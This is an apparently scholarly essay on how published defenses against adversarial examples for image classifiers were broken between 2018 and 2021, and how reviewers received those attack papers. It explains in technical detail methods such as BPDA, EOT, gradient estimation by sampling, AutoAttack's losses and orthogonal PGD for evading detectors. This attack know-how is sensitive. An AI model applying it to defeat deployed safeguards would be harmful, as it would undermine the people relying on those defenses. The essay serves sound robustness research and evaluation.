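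Only four of the nine teams had released complete source code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, and SAP's was not one of them. A referee who wanted to check the attack on SAP would have had to rebuild the defense independently, which is a lot of work for someone with several other papers to review. The error came to light because Athalye and colleagues had published their own code. They had already acknowledged in their award talk, under the heading "Did we get it right?", that they might still be wrong even though they had first reproduced each defense's original results and shown their findings to its creators.

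### How the field and ICML responded

Athalye and colleagues presumably started before ICLR's announcement, while the papers were still under review, because three days is very little time to rebuild and break seven defenses.

Simonite reported that academics debated some details of the claims, but few disputed that nobody knew how to protect neural networks from such attacks. The creators of the input transformations pointed out that their defense might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it rebuilt images, and Athalye and colleagues included this in a footnote. It doesn't support the original claim, which was about white-box attackers, but it is a fair point about where the defense might still be useful. In the acknowledgements, they also thank six researchers for discussing their defenses, from five of the seven broken papers (all but SAP and Defense-GAN).

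ICML accepted the paper as an oral presentation and lists it as one of two best papers of 2018, alongside a study of fairness in machine learning. Three other papers were runners-up. The conference had accepted more than 600 papers, according to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). Athalye and colleagues gave their award talk on the first day of the main conference, right after the opening lecture, which was also about AI and security, as an attendee recorded in *[ICML 2018] Day 2* (2018).

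The reviews are not public, and ICML's list of winners includes no reasons. In the conference programme, ICML says only that the awards honour some of the most promising research it accepted that year. Any explanation for the award therefore has to come from the paper itself and from comparing it with similar papers.

### Why this attack paper won

A reviewer could have made a good case that the paper lacked novelty. Gradient masking was a known problem, and the paper defines obfuscated gradients as a special case of it. EOT was a year old, and the simplest form of BPDA was five years old. Athalye and colleagues wrote that much of their advice on testing defenses had appeared in earlier work. The reviewers who rejected the attack on defensive distillation in 2016 had complained of its "limited novelty," though it was arguably no less original than this paper.

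Athalye and colleagues expected the objection. In their slides, they ask "Isn't this just gradient masking?" and answer that if it were, seven of nine ICLR defenses would not have relied on it. This is a weak argument that the concept was new, since researchers can repeat a known mistake, but a much better argument that the paper was important. If the problem was well known in theory, and most new defenses still had it and passed review, then the field had not understood it.

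The paper's explanation of why the defenses failed probably helped it win the award. Readers could use its three types of obfuscated gradients and five signs of them to examine new defenses, whereas a list of seven broken defenses would only have shown which papers to distrust. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still uses the three types. The ICML committee couldn't have known the classification would last, but it could see that the paper explained the failures in general terms.

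BPDA was also useful beyond the seven defenses, and other researchers reused it in 2020. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) used existing methods to reduce both white-box defenses at that year's CVPR, a large computer vision conference, to 0% accuracy. Athalye and Carlini presented the result as a short note, which suggests they didn't think breaking every white-box defense at a conference was enough for a major paper without a new technique. But two defenses are far fewer than the nine in the ICML paper, and they may never have wanted to write more than a note.

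The ICML paper's conclusion was harder to dismiss because it covered a whole conference. A team that breaks one defense may have picked an easy target, but Athalye and colleagues chose their targets by a rule and reported the two they couldn't break, so they could draw conclusions about how researchers were testing defenses in general. Breadth had not guaranteed similar recognition before, though. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper broke ten detectors, more than the number of defenses in the ICML paper, and also needed new loss functions, but it appeared at a workshop.

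The paper also gave constructive advice on how to evaluate a defense. In the slides for their regular ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues estimated that attacks made up about half of the paper, and they spent the talk on the other half, the advice. A committee reluctant to reward a purely negative result could have justified the award by that advice, or by the finding that adversarial training held up.

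Another attack paper at the same ICML makes these explanations harder to separate. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished a model's true robustness, against an adversary with unlimited computing power, from the approximation that researchers get by running particular attacks. They reduced the accuracy of several recent defenses to near zero using attacks that don't need gradients and so aren't hindered by gradient masking.

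Uesato and colleagues also had a general explanation, reusable methods and several broken defenses, but they received neither a best paper award nor a runner-up place. They had not systematically tested one conference's defenses, and their central concept is more abstract than the three types of obfuscated gradients. These differences may or may not have affected the awards. ICML gave two best paper awards for more than 600 papers, so almost every good paper went without one. The acceptance of both papers is therefore better evidence about ICML's reviewers than the award to one of them. In 2018, at least, papers whose main result was that other people's defenses fail could get through review at a leading machine-learning conference.

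Timing may have helped both. Many researchers were working on defenses in early 2018, and Simonite's article appeared in March, more than three months before ICML announced its awards. The committee had good reason to think the result mattered to people outside the small group who build and break defenses.

Athalye and colleagues used the award talk to ask for more papers like theirs, with a slide that reads "We need more re-evaluation papers." They pointed out that defense papers already spent about half their length on evaluation and that most authors had made a serious effort, but that a single paper can only do so much to test its own defense. They also advised anyone who wanted to build a defense to learn to break existing ones first, and suggested two targets: Defense-GAN, which they had only partly broken, and adversarial training, which they had not broken at all.

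## Thirteen broken defenses and their reviews at NeurIPS 2020

Two years after Athalye and colleagues asked for more re-evaluations, Carlini wrote one with Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, whose adversarial training had survived the 2018 study. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defenses, almost entirely with known techniques.

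NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its three reviews, the authors' reply and the meta-review. One reviewer questioned the paper's novelty and the authors responded, so readers can see both sides, which they can't do for the 2016 and 2018 papers.

### Choosing and attacking the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, which meant that independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate some idea clearly. They took only one of any two defenses that rested on the same idea or looked likely to fail in the same way. Some of the thirteen still failed in similar ways, but the paper covers every defense they initially picked.

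A hand-picked set can't establish what share of published defenses would fail, since experienced attackers may pick ones that look weak. Still, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be surprising if many published defenses were sound. If a third were sound, a random draw of thirteen would include no sound ones only about once in 200 tries.

For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper, wrote down guesses about what its tests might have missed, and looked for more clues in the source code. They then picked a loss function, ran an attack on it, and revised both as the results came in. Earlier attack papers had usually described only the attack that finally worked. Tramèr and colleagues also included their hypotheses and failed attempts, because they wanted readers to learn how to find an attack themselves.

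Many of the original tests failed because they used a badly chosen loss function. One example is the test of asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense with one detector for each class. After the classifier picks a label, only that label's detector checks the image. The defense's creators tested it with an attack that tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once, which is harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong label in turn, tried to fool the classifier and that label's detector, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

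This is what they changed for each defense, with the accuracy that remained unless the table says otherwise:

| Defense | Main change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Estimated gradients from many nearby images | 50% to 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Copied the logits of an ordinary image from another class | 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Targeted the one loss term, out of four, that mattered | 1% |
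| Sparse Fourier transform | Computed gradients through the whole defense | 14.8 changed pixels fool it, against 15 with no defense |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Used the loss the defense had trained with | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Removed steps that spoiled the gradient | 57% to 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Took larger steps and more of them | 48% to 0% |
| EMPIR | Averaged three models' outputs instead of counting votes | 1.5% |
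| Temporal dependency (speech) | Corrected the target for the first part of a recording | Attack always succeeds |
| Mixup inference | Averaged gradients over the defense's randomness | 57% to 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Added averaging to its creators' own attack | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Fooled one detector instead of all of them | 30% to 11% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Searched between the original image and a confident adversarial one | Under 1% |

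The defenses were broken to different degrees. Most ended up no better than an undefended model. Mixup inference combined with adversarial training kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but adversarial training alone keeps 42.5%, so mixup inference added almost nothing. ME-Net kept 15% even when Tramèr and colleagues removed its image-cleaning step, and they concluded that the underlying model was somewhat robust. They wrote that they meant only to show that the original tests were too weak, not to dismiss the ideas behind the defenses.

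### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew about the 2018 study and tried to build a defense that its methods could not touch. They changed only one part of the network, the activation function, which processes each layer's output before the next layer receives it. The usual choice sets negative values to zero. Theirs keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

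$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 3.10, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 3.10, 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.10, 0, 2.01 and 0 instead. If that layer multiplies the second value by 4 and the third by −4, their combined contribution jumps from about +8 to about −8. With several such layers, a change too small to see can make the network's output jump almost anywhere.

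Xiao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these jumps lie very close together, and closer still in wider layers. An attacker who follows the gradient reaches a jump almost immediately, and the gradient gives no information about what lies beyond it. They described their gradients as "undefined" rather than obfuscated. They also considered BPDA, a 2018 technique that replaces a troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They knew of no such approximation for their activation function, and argued that even if one existed, the attacker would need it in every layer, and the accumulated errors would make the gradient useless.

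That argument may well be right about BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues left the layers alone, treated the network as a single jagged function and smoothed that. At each step they made 20,000 small changes to the image and observed how the output moved. A standard estimate of this kind is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(L(x+\delta_i)-L(x)\big)\,\delta_i$$

where $L$ is the loss, $m$ is the number of small changes, and each change $\delta_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Changes that raised the loss pull the estimate towards themselves, and changes that lowered it push the estimate away. Individual jumps mostly cancel out, leaving the overall slope. Every value of $L$ comes from the real network, so no error builds up from layer to layer.

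One hundred steps of PGD with these gradients cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarially trained networks with an ordinary activation function stay far more accurate under attack, so k-winners-take-all made the network less robust, as thermometer encoding had in 2018.

The attack takes a lot of computation, about two million evaluations of the network per image. Averaging over random changes was already familiar from EOT, but EOT deals with defenses that behave randomly, and this defense doesn't. The paper's new step was to recognise that the defense's jumps were dense enough to treat as if they were random.

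### Larger steps and more of them

The attack on ensemble diversity required much less thought. The defense trains several models together and rewards them for spreading their predictions differently, in the hope that no single altered image will fool them all. It didn't appear to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues saw no need to adapt the standard attacks.

The defense's creators had tested it with PGD and several similar attacks, using ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Such an attack reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and trying each image three times cut it to 7%. A newer attack succeeded on the remaining images.

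That newer attack, which accounts for the last 7 percentage points, did not exist when the defense came out. The defense's creators could have found the other 41 by changing two settings and running the test for longer.

Reviewers could have caught the problems in some of the thirteen defenses themselves. The paper proposing the error-correcting defense reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so with ten equally common classes, no model can exceed 10% accuracy. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had accepted the thirteen papers between them, so whichever of them published the re-evaluation would also be publishing evidence that its own reviewers had missed errors.

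### More adaptive tests, same result

Defense authors had become more careful. In slides for an August talk with the same title as the paper, Tramèr (2020) counted the defenses in three re-evaluations that had come with an adaptive attack: none of the ten detectors from 2017, two of the seven defenses broken in 2018, and nine of the thirteen in 2020. Authors had also become more willing to share code, and all thirteen teams published theirs or provided it on request.

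The paper describes the same trend in words, from "close to zero" to a third to "nearly all". Nine of thirteen is about 69%, so "most" would have been more accurate than "nearly all". The count is slightly uncertain. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), an essay posted the day after the paper, says that only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, which would make the count ten. The paper's summaries also identify three without one, but they describe a fourth, on ensemble diversity, as tested only with standard attacks, which probably explains the difference.

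On either count, at least three of the teams had not attempted an adaptive attack, so the abstract goes too far when it says that the thirteen defenses failed "despite attempting to perform evaluations using adaptive attacks". None of the reviewers pointed this out, and Reviewer 3 repeated the claim in summarising the paper.

The three groups are also hard to compare. Most of the 2017 detectors were unpublished, while all thirteen of the 2020 defenses had passed review at a top conference. The count of seven for 2018 leaves out the two well-tested defenses that survived. The attackers' choice of defenses may therefore explain some of the rise, but the rise is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

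Tramèr and colleagues found that, in the new tests described as adaptive, authors commonly ran an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own. BPDA and EOT were the most popular choices, according to Tramèr's slides. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its evaluation used BPDA to get through the reconstruction but didn't average over the random choice of pixels.

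### Reviewer 1 asks for automation

NeurIPS's review page for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) contains the three reviews and the comments that the reviewers added after reading the authors' reply. It does not include scores.

Reviewer 1 thought the paper's main contribution was its guidance on testing defenses, but doubted that people would follow it. People proposing new defenses might neglect strong adaptive attacks "intentionally or unintentionally", and the arms race would go on. The reviewer therefore wanted the failures condensed into a few automated attacks that everyone could run. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had just published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and the reviewer asked how it compared. The reviewer also asked why attacks that query the model without using its gradients wouldn't be enough to break all thirteen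 defenses.

This challenged one of the paper's central claims, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all only to 19%, while their own attack reduced it to zero. They added that five of the thirteen defenses try to detect adversarial examples, and that AutoAttack was not built to handle such defenses. The attacker has to find a loss function that accounts for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector, which is usually the difficult part.

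They also described how to build a worthless defense that AutoAttack cannot break. The designer takes a defense that already resists AutoAttack's query-based attacks and adds a rounding step so that the gradient-based ones fail too. A person would recognize within minutes that the rounding adds no real robustness. In the final paper they turned this into an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They said that query-based attacks alone routinely fail against randomized defenses.

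After the reply, Reviewer 1 found the comparison with AutoAttack much clearer and said that most of the concerns had been settled. The reply shows that AutoAttack was not enough in 2020, but it barely addresses the reviewer's other worry, that careful advice is wasted on authors who don't want to follow it. A mediocre test that everyone has to run could catch more bad defenses than an excellent one that few people use.

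The claim about automation was also too strong. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) broke hand-made attacks into parts: basic attack methods, loss functions, and ways of making a network easier to attack, such as BPDA or deleting a layer. Their program searches for a combination that works against a given defense. They tested it on 24 defenses. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14.

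Yao and colleagues said they had automated only some of the work and that experts would still have to invent new parts. Several parts of their program came from the 2020 paper and earlier attack papers. So Reviewer 1 got roughly the tool they had asked for, but it depended on people having first broken defenses by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could do the whole job.

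### Reviewer 2 asks for precise adversary models

Reviewer 2, who described themselves as a security expert with a long publication record, was the most positive about the paper's purpose. They considered it important because it showed "the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". Carlini recalls nearly the opposite complaint from 2016, that such work wasn't computer security.

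A reviewer complained that the paper did not say precisely what each attacker could do. An attack is more impressive if it works for a weaker attacker, so the reviewer wanted to know whether each attacker could see the training data, the gradients, the model's scores or only its final label. Tramèr and colleagues apologised for the omission and replied that all thirteen defenses claimed white-box robustness and that every attack kept to the limits used in the original tests. When they used a method that needs only the model's outputs, they did so to get around masked gradients.

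The reviewer was not satisfied, and wrote afterwards that saying "white box" was not sufficient. They added that a black-box attacker can in some ways be more powerful, and cited *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). An attacker who knows everything can do whatever a less informed one can, so this makes sense only if "white-box" means something narrower. The reviewer thought machine-learning researchers often used the term to mean only that the attacker can compute gradients. A masked gradient is of little use to such an attacker, while one with the training data and the model's outputs can train a copy and attack that.

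The objection matters fairly little to the paper's main claim. The defenses' authors had said that their models would withstand an attacker with full knowledge, so a successful attack with that knowledge is enough to refute them. More precision could have strengthened some of the results, though. In principle, the smoothing attack on k-winners-take-all needs only the network's outputs, so it might also work for someone who can't see inside the model, if the system allowed two million queries per image. *Beware the Black-Box* pointed out that Tramèr and colleagues had suggested a query-based attack might do well against this defense but had not tested one. It then selected the defense for its own black-box tests.

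### Reviewer 3 objects to the lack of novelty

Reviewer 3 liked much about the paper, including its clarity, its code, and the authors' correspondence with the teams whose defenses they had broken. Twelve of the thirteen teams had confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other never responded. The reviewer called the testing of defenses "a burning issue" but criticized the paper's contribution.

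The reviewer found the significance of the new paper "hard to evaluate" because Carlini and Wagner's work on ten broken detectors and the 2018 study had already established that defenses often fail against stronger attacks, and the 2019 guide had already explained how to test them. The reviewer also objected that most of the defenses were broken with EOT, BPDA or better-tuned PGD, all of them already in the literature, "hence the technical part is not novel".

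The reviewer made exceptions for the classification of attack themes, which seemed new to them, and for "some new tricks" such as multi-targeted attacks, which try each wrong label in turn. But Tramèr and colleagues had credited the multi-targeted attack to a 2019 paper by other researchers. The reviewer knew the field well enough to list four relevant earlier works but still mistook an existing technique for a new one, which suggests that judgements of novelty can be unreliable.

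Reviewer 3 also asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed an adapted attack. If better settings for PGD were enough for many of them, an automated tool should have broken those too, and the paper's results would have undermined its message. Judging by the paper's short accounts, ensemble diversity is the only defense for which better settings were clearly almost enough on their own. The other twelve attacks also changed the loss, how gradients were computed, or which part of the defense was attacked. Many of these changes are small, but a program that only adjusts step sizes would not have made them.

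In their reply, Tramèr and colleagues accepted the description of their techniques but rejected the conclusion. They considered the use of existing techniques "a strength rather than a weakness", because new ones might have led readers to think that the field still lacked the means to test defenses properly. Since existing tools were enough to break all thirteen defenses, they reasoned, the fault had to lie in how people used them. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical" and argued that another new attack would not fix it.

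They also said the result differed from earlier ones because defense authors had lacked the motivation and tools for strong adaptive tests when Carlini and Wagner broke the ten detectors, and even in 2018. By 2020, nearly all the teams said they had followed current best practice, but their defenses still failed.

Reviewer 3 wrote afterwards that the authors had answered the concerns about related work and that including the discussion would improve the paper. The reviewer did not say whether they had changed their mind about technical novelty.

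### A lukewarm acceptance

NeurIPS's brief meta-review (2020) recommended accepting the paper. The first reviews had been mixed, with concerns about the choice of defenses and the analysis. After several rounds of discussion and a rebuttal that the area chair considered good, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper "has its value although being not perfect".

The concern about how the authors chose the defenses barely appears in the three published reviews. Reviewer 1 praised the range of defenses, and Reviewer 3 mainly thought there were too many for the space. The reviewers added comments after the rebuttal and may have changed other passages too, or the concern may have come up only in their private discussion. The authors did change how they described the choice. Their February 2020 abstract describes the defenses as "chosen for illustrative and pedagogical purposes", while the published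 abstract says they illustrate "a diverse set of defense strategies".

The area chair doesn't mention the novelty objection by name in the meta-review or say that it was wrong. The wording suggests that the reviewers decided the paper was useful enough to accept despite its faults. A paper with the same weaknesses and a poorer rebuttal might well have been rejected.

### When a repeated finding is still informative

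The argument for using old tools is good as far as it goes. Researchers who propose a defense can fairly say that they had no way of testing it against an attack that needs a new technique, but they and their reviewers could have found a flaw that published techniques expose. Because the paper set out to show poor testing practice, the age of its tools is part of the evidence, and cleverer attacks would have weakened its case.

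The same argument would justify publishing almost any later attack paper. Suppose someone submits a break of a fourteenth defense that, like ME-Net, was tested with BPDA but without averaging over randomness. The original testing was poor, and existing tools could have revealed the flaw, but anyone who has read about the first thirteen breaks would learn very little from this one. Using known techniques isn't a fault in an attack paper, but it also isn't a sufficient reason to publish one.

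A better test is whether the result changes what a well-informed reader believes. In 2018 such a reader could reasonably have thought that defenses failed because their authors hadn't tried to break them. By 2020 most authors were trying, so it was an open question whether that was enough. Carlini wrote that he had expected to find that things had "undeniably" improved. Since the result surprised one of the people who had broken the most defenses, Reviewer 3 was wrong to treat it as merely a repeat.

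However, only the nine or ten defenses with an adaptive test are relevant to that question. The other three or four failed for a well-known reason. The paper would have been more convincing if it had separated the two groups, and it would have been more useful for a reviewer to request that than a new attack.

Carlini also conceded much of Reviewer 3's case before anyone had reviewed the paper. In the same essay, he wrote that the defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones and that there was no "new deep lesson" in how they broke. Many of their creators had made gradient descent harder without making the model robust, and had argued at length that they had avoided this mistake. The authors and the reviewer mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether a paper can deserve publication for showing that a known mistake persists among people who are trying to avoid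 it.

Papers that re-evaluate published defenses can merit acceptance more than once, but probably not many times in a row. If nothing relevant has changed since the last re-evaluation, a reviewer can fairly ask the authors for more than another list of failures. They could choose defenses by a rule, so that readers learn how common the problem is, or explain failures that nobody had understood. Breaking a single widely used defense is different because the people relying on it need to know, even if the attack is routine.

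Reviewer 3's request for a clear comparison with earlier work was fair by this standard, and the authors could meet it in a page. The suggestion to cover only the few most interesting defenses in the main text was less helpful. It would have left room for the explanation that Reviewers 1 and 3 wanted, but the paper's evidence about the field was the number of different defenses that had failed. Defenses such as ensemble diversity, whose flaws were the least interesting, are among the clearest signs of careless testing.

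### Who has a reason to break a defense

Carlini's essay also gives three reasons why weak tests persist. First, testing a defense is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Second, too few reviewers can do it, given that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between fifty and a hundred defense papers, so some bad ones get through by luck. Third, authors have no incentive to test thoroughly. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish because, as Carlini puts it, "people don't accept negative results".

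He argues that a strong attack takes time, nobody demands one, and a successful one ruins the paper. He does not accuse anyone of running weak tests on purpose. He adds that reviewers make this worse by expecting high accuracy against every kind of attacker. Authors who make narrower claims, which might be true, get rejected, while many of those who claim to meet that expectation are wrong.

The essay is one researcher's opinion, without data on rejected papers, and its first two causes might explain most of the failures. The incentive argument fits the trend in adaptive tests well. Reviewers can easily see whether a defense paper includes an adaptive attack, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the attack is any good, so authors have learned to include one but have less reason to improve it. Tramèr seems to have had the same problem in mind when he told his audience that evaluation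 guidelines were more than a checklist "to appease reviewers", and asked whether they would use a non-adaptive attack if someone offered them a million dollars to break their own defense.

If Carlini is right, most serious tests of a defense will come from people who didn't create it, and they need a reason to spend their time on it, most obviously publication. A reviewer who rejects an attack paper because another broken defense is no longer news may be right about that paper, but also makes it less likely that anyone will check the next defense.

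The original authors rarely correct the record. Tramèr knew of about forty white-box defenses that someone had publicly broken. Authors had withdrawn one of the papers before publication and amended the preprint of another. He also drew on his own experience, since researchers still often cited one of his defenses as effective against black-box attacks after others had developed much stronger attacks.

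## Breaks published as standard tests and automated tools

In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer asked Tramèr and colleagues how their attacks compared with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks released that March. Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 defense papers in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Nearly every model was less robust than its creators had reported, and a few had almost no robustness. ICML accepted the paper that year.

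As far as Croce and Hein knew, nobody had independently tested so many defenses before, but they wrote that the main goal of the experiment was to show how well AutoAttack worked. That emphasis could help in review, because a reviewer tired of papers about broken defenses may still want a better way to test new ones.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein blamed many bad evaluations on two features of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which evaluators often choose badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, as it did with defensive distillation.

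Croce and Hein's replacement for PGD, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run). At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it didn't do so at the last check and hasn't found a higher loss since. After halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss and the same number of steps. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the models.

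They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any other class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The loss is positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. If the logits are 8, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/7, or about −0.71. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so a defense can't hide the gradient by inflating its logits.

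One CIFAR-10 model from 2019 classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, but a version with the new loss lowered it to 41.2%.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, plus two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that gets an image misclassified. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

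The four attacks use the same settings for every model and dataset. This works because they tend to fail on different models. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss did up to 89 percentage points worse than the best of the four, and Square Attack up to 70 points worse, but at least one attack did well on every model. Fixed settings also prevent the kind of error that spoiled the test of ensemble diversity.

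### What happened to the reported scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's accuracy fell from a reported 64% to zero. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging gradients over the randomness. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

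Most of the other models lost only a few points. The adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47% to 44%. Only one model's score did not fall. Its team had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, and AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than theirs. A careful team could evidently test its own defense about as well as AutoAttack, but with much more computation.

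The results also ranked the defenses, which helps readers choose what to build on as well as what to avoid. The most robust models all used some variant of adversarial training, while several defenses published with claims of record robustness scored clearly below the original 2017 version.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. ICML did not publish its reviews, so nobody outside the committee can tell whether the reviewers cared more about the method or about the broken models.

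### RobustBench and the defenses it excludes

Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defenses based on AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of accepting the scores in defense papers, and by 2021 the ranking held more than 120 evaluations. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each defense, and they invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks.

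Croce and colleagues rank only defenses whose models have usable gradients, give the same answer each time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude roughly the three types of obfuscated gradient identified in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defenses usually make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They admit that the rules could bias the ranking and promise to relax them if better tests appear.

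RobustBench's rules also shift the burden of proof to whoever proposes a defense, because a defense with obfuscated gradients doesn't get a score. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to break each such defense before anyone would dismiss it.

An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on researchers to submit their attacks on published defenses. Croce and colleagues report that submissions were too infrequent to keep the site up to date. This fits Carlini's complaint that researchers have too little reason to check each other's defenses, and it is a practical argument for automation, even though automation has limits.

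AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that satisfy the rules, as it did with k-winners-take-all, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues had cited against automated tests. Its creators had reported 52.4% accuracy for one model, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Auto-PGD with the new loss cut accuracy from 79.3% to 32.3%. FAB did not fool the model on any image, but Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 further points. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

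In response to this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that its result may be unreliable. The warning appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve, which is a known sign of masked gradients. At the time, k-winners-take-all was the only entry in the ranking with this warning.

In the paper's acknowledgements, Croce and colleagues thank the reviewers from both rounds of the NeurIPS 2021 datasets and benchmarks track for helping to make the discussion of standardised and adaptive attacks "more balanced". Reviewers who knew the argument against automation had apparently found the first version too one-sided. The mention of two rounds also suggests that the paper was not accepted on its first submission.

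*VanillaBench* (2026), which adds undefended models for comparison, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. RobustBench still bases its ranking on AutoAttack.

A standard test such as AutoAttack makes some attack papers unnecessary. If AutoAttack breaks a defense, the defense's authors should find that out before submission, and a reviewer can reject their paper for leaving the test out. An attack paper written after 2020 has to show something that AutoAttack misses.

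### How reviewers received other new methods

Reviewers may object that an attack lacks novelty even when it is a reusable method, as the reviews of one attack that came out before AutoAttack show. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general-purpose attack for testing defenses. The attack starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem to find the most promising direction. Brendel later helped break the thirteen defenses of 2020.

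NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its three reviews. Reviewer 1 saw "major algorithmic and empirical contributions" and liked that the attack has only one setting to tune. Reviewer 2 thought the method was original but warned that others could quickly supersede it. Reviewer 3 called it a straightforward extension of an attack that Brendel had published in 2018 and judged its novelty "quite minimal for a NeurIPS paper". This reviewer also found the paper hard to follow and doubted that lower sensitivity to the learning rate mattered as much as the authors claimed.

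Reviewer 3 wrote that the authors' reply explained well what the paper added to the 2018 attack, and changed the score to a 6.

Reviewer 3 in 2019 complained only about the method, so the authors could answer by listing what was new in it. When Tramèr and colleagues faced an objection a year later, they had no new technique to point to and had to defend the finding itself. An objection to a new method seems easier to answer, but two papers are too few to establish a pattern.

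Reviewer 2's warning was sound. AutoAttack appeared eight months after the paper's first version, and Croce and Hein did not include Brendel's attack as one of AutoAttack's four.

AutoAttack did not cover detectors, as Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Attacks usually try to fool a classifier and its detector together by adding their losses, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets their relative importance. But the right weight is hard to find and may change during the search. The attack can then use most of its perturbation budget on the detector while the classifier is still correct, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste.

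They first tried working on one goal at a time. If the classifier is still right, the attacker takes a step to fool it, and otherwise takes a step to fool the detector. This can work well, but the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step towards one goal may undo progress towards the other. Their main attack therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. With $u$ as the gradient for the classifier and $v$ as the gradient for the detector, a step against the classifier follows

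$$u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels. Brightening either one would help fool the classifier, but brightening the first would also trigger the detector. The attacker brightens only the second, so the detector's output hardly changes.

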